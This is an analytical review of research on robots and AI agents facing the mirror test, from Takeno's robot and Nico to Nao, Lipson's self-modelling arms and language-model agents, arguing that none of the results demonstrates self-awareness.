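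A result supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The robot's program produces the label whenever the match rate is high enough, whether or not the robot is self-aware. The label is therefore equally likely in both cases, so seeing it gives no reason to think self-awareness more or less probable.

Takeno argues that the robot's great advantage is that scientists can inspect every part of it, whereas they cannot fully investigate how a dolphin or a person comes to recognise a reflection. He is right that this makes robots useful for studying mechanisms. But passing the test is informative about animals because scientists don't know how they recognise a reflection, and that reason doesn't apply to a robot they can fully inspect.

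A good reply to this argument is that explaining how something works does not show that it isn't there. If neuroscientists traced every step by which a person recognises their reflection, nobody would conclude that the person had no self-awareness. Perhaps self-awareness is just comparing one's own behaviour with what one sees. In that case, the robot could not run its program without being self-aware, and the comparison of probabilities would not apply.

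The rejoinder answers anyone who says that a robot cannot be self-aware because engineers understand its program. But it also makes the mirror test unnecessary, because if self-awareness consists in a certain mechanism, one can find out whether a robot has it by reading the code. Takeno would then need a reason to equate self-awareness with his mechanism in particular, since Stoytchev's robot arm and Nico distinguish "self" from "other" by different means.

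### What machine consciousness researchers concluded

Pentti Haikonen, who designs machines intended to be conscious, argued in *Reflections of Consciousness* (2007) that very simple machinery can pass the mirror test, so passing does not by itself demonstrate self-consciousness. His abstract does not mention Takeno, and the argument applies to mirror-testing machines in general. Haikonen also outlined a more complex machine that would pass and might count as self-conscious, which implies that the difference lies in a machine's internal workings.

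The roboticist Alan Winfield reached a similar view in Robohub's *Robot know thyself* (2012). He imagined a robot that compares its camera picture with a stored picture of itself and lights a lamp to signal "that's me!" when they match. Because such a robot would be trivial to build, Winfield was sceptical of any robot said to pass the mirror test. He doesn't name Takeno either. Takeno's robot compares movement rather than appearance, but it also turns on a light when the comparison succeeds. Winfield's example is also relevant to the wrasse, because a machine with a stored picture of its own face could tell its photograph from a stranger's.

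Winfield proposed that a machine is minimally self-aware if it monitors some internal property and responds appropriately when that property changes. A robot that switches on a low-battery light would qualify. Takeno's robot could probably qualify too, even without a mirror, because it monitors its own last movement, but this kind of self-awareness is far weaker than knowing that one exists.

On his blog Conscious Robots, Arrabales granted Takeno's robot access consciousness, but even that may be too generous. The robot uses the movement it perceives to choose its next movement, so information about that movement is available for controlling action, but the label "self" is not. Access consciousness therefore fits the robot's perception of a moving partner better than its recognition of itself. Granting it also leaves open whether the robot has phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there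 is something it is like to be the robot.

The most favourable mention comes from James Reggia's group at the University of Maryland. In *Humanoid Cognitive Robots That Learn by Imitating*, Reggia, Katz and Davis (2018) look for "computational correlates" of phenomenal consciousness, which are kinds of neural computation that accompany conscious processing but not unconscious processing. They list having a self-model as one candidate, and cite Takeno for showing that robots controlled by neural networks can pass the mirror test used with animals. This credits him with too much, because his robot never took the mark test. They call the candidates intriguing, but write that there is "currently no convincing implementation" of consciousness in a machine.

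A self-model would count as a correlate of consciousness, by their own definition, only if it were absent from unconscious processing. That is doubtful even in people, who seem to rely on some model of their bodies when they keep their balance or duck under branches without thinking. If self-models were a correlate, they would be worth studying, but that would not settle the matter for Takeno, because it would not show that every machine with one is conscious.

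### Takeno's answer

In his 2008 paper, Takeno groups Haikonen's work with Yale's as engineering that reproduces a result without explaining consciousness. He gives the example of a robot that recognises family members and their smiles without anything like human consciousness.

With this answer, Takeno concedes Haikonen's main point. If an engineering-based robot can pass the mirror test without being conscious, passing does not show consciousness. Yet Takeno writes in the same paper that he calls his robot conscious "because it achieved mirror image cognition of its self". He cannot consistently accept that reason for his own robot and reject it for Nico, so his claim has to rest on his theory instead.

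The mirror result could still support Takeno's claim if it were evidence for his theory. Takeno suggests that it is when he says that MoNADs can explain many phenomena of human consciousness, but he adds that this is natural because he derived his definition from those phenomena. Explaining them therefore adds little support for the theory. The mirror experiment would test the theory if it predicted that robots without MoNADs would fail, but Nico would be a counterexample to that prediction.

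Takeno's theory gives a special role to the neurons that perception and action share. He could test that role by building a second robot that copied its partner and counted matches in the same way but kept perception and action in separate networks. If this robot did just as well at the mirror, the shared neurons would not explain the result. His 2008 paper reports no such comparison.

Takeno compares choosing his approach to preferring Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy to the older earth-centred system. Both systems could predict roughly where the planets would appear, so those predictions alone could not show which was right. Galileo's telescope observations helped settle the question by showing that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which the earth-centred system ruled out. Takeno has not identified anything comparable that a conscious robot would do at a mirror but one merely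 engineered to pass the test would not.

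## Later robots that use mirrors or learn models of their own bodies

Takeno's robot only compared movements at the mirror. Some later robots used a mirror to locate an arm or find a mark, and others learned models of their own bodies without one. These machines differ from Takeno's in what they represent about themselves, whether they learn it, what task, if any, they perform with a mirror, and what their makers claim.

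### Nico's second career at the mirror

In 2012 Justin Hart, a doctoral student at Yale, and Brian Scassellati gave the humanoid robot Nico the task of using a mirror to work out where things are. Nico's earlier programs had sorted moving objects into "self" and "other".

Nico had already learned how its arm and cameras were related in space, so it could use the positions of its joints to calculate where its hand should be. In *Mirror Perspective-Taking with a Humanoid Robot*, Hart and Scassellati (2012) added the mirror to this model. A flat mirror shows a scene as it would look to a camera behind the glass. Nico held its hand in several poses, observed each one in the mirror, and calculated the viewpoint that best fitted all the observations. It could then use that viewpoint as a virtual camera to work out an object's position from its reflection.

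When Nico saw its hand in the mirror, the hand's reconstructed position differed from the model's prediction by 31.55 mm on average, compared with 5.12 mm when Nico saw the hand directly. Within the camera image, the average errors were 18.47 pixels with the mirror and 5.66 pixels without it.

This version of Nico represents how a body and its reflection are related in space, which Takeno's robot could not do. However, the calculation assumes that the hand in the mirror is Nico's own, whereas Takeno's robot had to determine whether a reflection was its own.

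Hart also planned a version of the mark test. He told Yale Daily News that Nico would learn a three-dimensional model of its body and colouring. He would then change part of its appearance, and Nico would have to identify the change in a reflective surface. Gallup's chimpanzees had to find the mark on their own bodies, whereas Nico would only have to report a difference. Ambarish Goswami of the Honda Research Institute told the newspaper that such a test was "purely an image-processing program" and that no robot could be self-aware in the way an animal is. His first point is sound, since a program could pass by comparing a stored model with a picture. The second is about robots in general, so it needs an argument that goes beyond this test.

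Press reports on the project differed widely. On 24 August 2012, Nanowerk's *Using robots to study self-awareness* (2012) described it as research into human self-awareness that used a robot as a model. The same day, Yirka (2012), in *Robot NICO learning self awareness using mirrors*, reported that Hart and Scassellati expected Nico to pass the mirror test within a couple of months. According to Gizmodo's *No, we didn't just create a self-aware robot*, the website KurzweilAI announced that Nico had already achieved self-awareness.

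Gizmodo replied that Nico had not taken the mirror test and had only located its arm, with a margin of error of two centimetres. That figure matches neither of the averages in the paper, but the objection doesn't depend on the figure. The article also argued that a self-aware robot would need something corresponding to the brain regions involved in human self-awareness. This claim is much more contestable, and it isn't needed to show that the headlines were wrong.

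There seems to be no later report that Nico passed the planned test. *Robot in the mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier work on robots and mirrors. It cites Hart's 2014 thesis for its methods in computer vision and geometry, but doesn't mention Nico passing a mark test.

### A Nao that reaches for a mark

Hoffmann and colleagues came closest to the mark test, using Nao, a small commercial humanoid. They divide the test into three stages: the subject recognises itself in the mirror, notices that the mark doesn't belong on its face, and reaches for the mark. Their main technical contribution was to the second stage.

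The robot learned the normal appearance of its face from images of its reflection, taken with its head at slightly different angles. Hoffmann's team tried two kinds of neural network. One was an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The other generated the expected image directly from the angles of the head joints. The team trained both only on unmarked faces, so a mark showed up as a difference between the predicted image and the real one.

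A large difference does not always mean a mark, because some parts of the face, such as the eyes, are always hard to predict. The program therefore calculates how surprising the error is at each pixel:

saliency = (current error − usual error) ÷ variance of the error

Suppose the current error is 0.30 at two pixels, one on the eye and one on the cheek, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The saliency is 2.5 at the eye pixel, where the usual error is 0.20 and the variance is 0.04. It is 280 at the cheek pixel, where the usual error is 0.02 and the variance is 0.001, so the program would pick out the cheek.

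The team first tested this on simulated images. They trained the networks on about 1,000 images and used software to add coloured squares to about 260 others. The two networks located the squares about equally well. When the team left out the variance, many other parts of the face stood out and the program no longer isolated the mark properly.

For the real robot, Hoffmann and colleagues trained the joint-angle network on 800 images of its reflection, then stuck notes of various colours and sizes on its face. They moved the note after each attempt. The Nao reached towards the notes. A second Nao with a very different face did the same after retraining. They show examples of successful trials but give no success rate for the reaching.

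They acknowledge how much they engineered. They assumed that the robot could already identify itself in the mirror. To teach it to reach for marks, they moved its head and arm by hand into the right positions, and a small network learned which joint angles matched each mark's position in the image. Finding a mark then triggered the movement automatically. Gallup's complaint about the trained pigeons also applies to this robot.

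The missing first stage matters most for the comparison with Takeno. If the mirror were replaced by an identical Nao with a note on its face and its head at the same angle, the robot would presumably still reach for its own face. Hoffmann and colleagues see a similar problem in tests on animals. An animal that mistakes its reflection for another individual might check its own face for the same mark, so they suggest also showing subjects a face that isn't theirs. Takeno's robot has the opposite limitation, since it classifies the figure in the mirror but does nothing with the result.

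### Identical robots and inner speech

Yi Zeng and colleagues addressed the question that the Nao experiment left out. *BrainCog* (2022) describes their test, in which three identical-looking robots stand in front of a mirror and move their arms at random at the same time. Each robot has to find its own image. During training, it learns how the angle of its arm corresponds to the angle it sees. In the test, it predicts how its next movement will look and chooses the image that best fits the prediction.

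The robots move at random, as Nico did in 2007, so a match cannot result from copying. Each robot also compares several images, whereas Takeno's program judged one partner at a time. The test excludes chance resemblance, but it does not include the deliberate copying that Takeno used in his third experiment, because the other two robots do not try to imitate the one being tested.

In *Robot passes the mirror test by inner speech* (2021), Arianna Pipitone and Antonio Chella describe a robot that puts what it perceives into words and reasons in a dialogue with itself to infer whether it is the robot in the mirror. People can follow its reasoning, but the words alone don't show that it has a concept of itself, because its designers supplied the means of reasoning. In *MirrorBench* (2026), Guo, Ye and colleagues similarly criticize robot mirror tests in general because researchers tend to simplify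 the test or give the machine a great deal of prior knowledge.

### Robots that learn their own bodies

Hod Lipson's group at Columbia University has worked for two decades on self-models, which are a robot's internal representations of its own body that predict the results of its actions. In 2006, the group's robots could build only simple stick-figure simulations of themselves. By 2019, Columbia Engineering reported, a robot arm with four joints could learn a self-model from about a thousand random movements. The arm used the model to plan two tasks, and revised the model after the researchers changed the arm's shape to imitate damage.

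In 2022 the group surrounded an arm with five cameras and let it move freely for about three hours. The resulting model predicted the space the arm would occupy, with an error of about 1% of its workspace.

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson reduced the equipment to one ordinary camera. Their program takes a set of joint angles and a point in space and predicts whether the arm will occupy that point. By doing this for many points, it can draw the silhouette the camera should see. It learns by comparing these predicted silhouettes with real ones. The team used 10,000 images for training and validation and another 2,000 for testing. The program predicted silhouettes more accurately than a method that retrieved the training image with the most similar joint angles.

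The robot can plan by trying out joint angles in this model before it moves. It followed a spiral path and steered around obstacles whose positions it already knew. To imitate damage, Hu and colleagues fitted a bent part to the arm, so it no longer looked as the model predicted. Retraining the model on new images made its predictions match the arm again. The arm detects a bend much as the Nao detects a note on its face, by a mismatch between its predicted and observed appearance.

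Hu and colleagues compare the arm's learning to a person learning in front of a mirror, although the arm was filmed by a fixed camera and didn't use a mirror. The group later used a real mirror to train a robot face. Columbia Engineering reported in January 2026 that the robot learned to use its 26 facial motors by watching its reflection, then learned to imitate human lip movements from videos.

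Lipson called self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness" in Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), but conceded that what the arm had was "trivial compared to that of humans". In Columbia Engineering's later *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves*, about the single-camera work, the researchers called the ability "Kinematic Self-Awareness". MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* similarly attributes "a kind of bodily self-awareness" to a system that learns from a camera how a robot responds to commands.

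In Mind Matters' *That Robot Is Not Self-Aware*, Jay Richards objected to calling the 2019 arm self-aware. He said that the robot understood nothing and that its program only applied statistical algorithms in a new way. He asserted this more than he argued for it, since he did not explain why such algorithms could never amount to understanding. More usefully, he pointed out that the original paper mentions self-awareness only once, in a conjecture about how the trait evolved in humans, and that newspapers turned this into a story about self-aware machines.

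A better objection is that an engineer could build an equally accurate simulation of the arm on a laptop, and nobody would call the laptop self-aware. Lipson's group can answer that the arm's model controls the body it describes, which makes it a self-model in a useful sense. But this shows only that the robot has usable information about its body, not that it knows it exists.

*Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) points out that the single-camera method relied on clean silhouettes taken against white backgrounds. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, warn that a model can fit images well and still be wrong about how the joints move. Their October 2026 system represents the joint axes explicitly. Its median error in predicting the position of a real arm's tip was 6.4 mm, while a calibrated standard model was typically off by 11.7 mm. They present their system as a tool for control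 and make no claim about awareness.

### Finding the right body first

*Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid with 29 joints that had to work out which body to model, unlike a robot alone in front of a white background. An external camera showed it alongside a person or, in simulation, an identical robot.

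The program was trained without labels showing which outline belonged to the robot. It learned to match the robot's joint angles and heading to an outline in the current frame better than to any outline in frames from other moments. The other body in the scene, either a person or an identical robot, moves independently, so only the robot's own outline can match reliably. On new images, the program chose correctly 99.69% of the time beside a person and 99.50% beside the identical robot. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received the same scenes and joint angles without this training, scored between 43% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

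The program then used the outlines it had chosen to learn a three-dimensional self-model. The model's overlap with the robot's true shape, where 1 is perfect, was 0.90. When Chen and colleagues deliberately swapped outlines so that a tenth were wrong, the overlap fell to 0.87, and with half of them wrong it fell to 0.11. The real robot used its self-model to reach for a light and came close enough to switch it on in 44 of 50 trials.

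Here, sorting "self" from "other" affects what the robot can do, which it did not in Takeno's experiments. Chen and colleagues also define the self much as Takeno does, as the visible body whose changes match the robot's internal state. They call this an operational definition and infer nothing from it about consciousness.

Their test has two limits that matter for the comparison. The program always chooses one of two outlines, so it cannot reject both. The simulated twin also held poses unrelated to the robot's. If it had copied the robot's pose exactly, the outlines would have been identical and the program could not have told them apart.

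### Robots and agents run by language models

Multimodal language models, which process images as well as text, now let a machine describe itself in words that its makers did not write. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, connected Gemini 2.0 Flash to a wheeled robot and asked it to infer from the sensor data what kind of thing it was. It first called itself a "static sensing unit", but later described a mobile indoor robot. Another language model scored its answers, and its self-identification averaged 3.27 out of 5. Without the camera, the average fell to 1.66, and Gemini often identified itself as a drone.

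Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the system developed coherent self-recognition, a foundation for what they call artificial selfhood. But the scores can be explained without self-recognition, because a person given the same readings and pictures could work out that they came from a wheeled robot. The scoring was also generous, since the model's size estimates averaged 3.14 out of 5 even though they were wrong by 41% to 56% in each dimension.

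Guo and colleagues returned to the mark test with a simulation in which a model is shown a body in front of a mirror and has to steer the body's hand to a mark on it. They tested 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in half of the trials when the instructions mentioned the mirror and explained how to reason about it, but in only 9% without the explanation. When the instructions didn't mention a mirror, success fell to almost zero for nearly every model, while people succeeded every time. Some models kept steering the hand towards the reflected body instead of the real one.

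In *MIRROR on the Wall* (2026), Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues used an easier task and some newer models. A simulated agent could learn the colour of its own body only from a mirror, and then had to go to a cube of the same colour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, choosing correctly in about 90% of trials. Without a mirror, it still chose correctly in 52% and named a colour for itself in every trial, although it had no evidence of its colour. When the instructions gave it a false colour, its success rate fell to 14%, even though it had looked in the mirror every time.

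These controls show that a fluent statement about oneself proves little. Ziliotto and colleagues say they are studying functional self-identification, not self-awareness in the philosophical sense.

### How the machines compare

| Machine | What it represents about itself | How it gets this | Task at the mirror | Makers' claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeno's Khepera II | How often its behaviour matches its partner's | Trained modules and a fixed threshold | Class the partner as self or other | Self-awareness |
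| Nico, 2012 (Hart and Scassellati) | Where its arm is relative to its cameras | Learned | Work out the mirror's viewpoint | An early form of self-knowledge |
| Three identical robots (*BrainCog*) | How its arm movements will look | Learned | Find its own image among three | Mirror self-recognition |
| Nao (Hoffmann and colleagues) | What its face looks like | Learned, with hand-guided reaching | Reach for a mark | A partly engineered pass |
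| Columbia arm (Hu and colleagues) | The space its body occupies | Learned | None | Kinematic self-awareness |
| Humanoid (Chen and colleagues) | Which body is its own, and its shape | Learned | None | Bodily self-representation |
| Simulated agents (Ziliotto and colleagues) | Its body colour | Inferred during the task | Find its colour and act on it | Functional self-identification |

Zeng's robots were tested with randomly moving partners, a condition for which Takeno gave no figure, and several later machines use representations of themselves to guide their actions. But none of these tests shows that a machine can tell its reflection from a twin that copies its movements closely and without delay.

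None of the physical robots both worked out whose reflection it was seeing and used that reflection to find a mark on its body. Ziliotto's agents came closest, in trials with up to six other agents in the room. The best model chose the right cube in 71% of these trials, but some of the other agents could be the same colour as it, so it might have chosen correctly after mistaking another agent's reflection for its own.

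The argument from known mechanisms still applies to the purpose-built robots, since their programs explain their success without self-awareness. It is harder to apply to language models, because nobody can tell from their code why they give a particular answer. But they have learned from vast amounts of human writing about mirrors and selves, so they can produce the right words without recognising themselves in a mirror. An agent does this when it names its own colour in a room that has no mirror.
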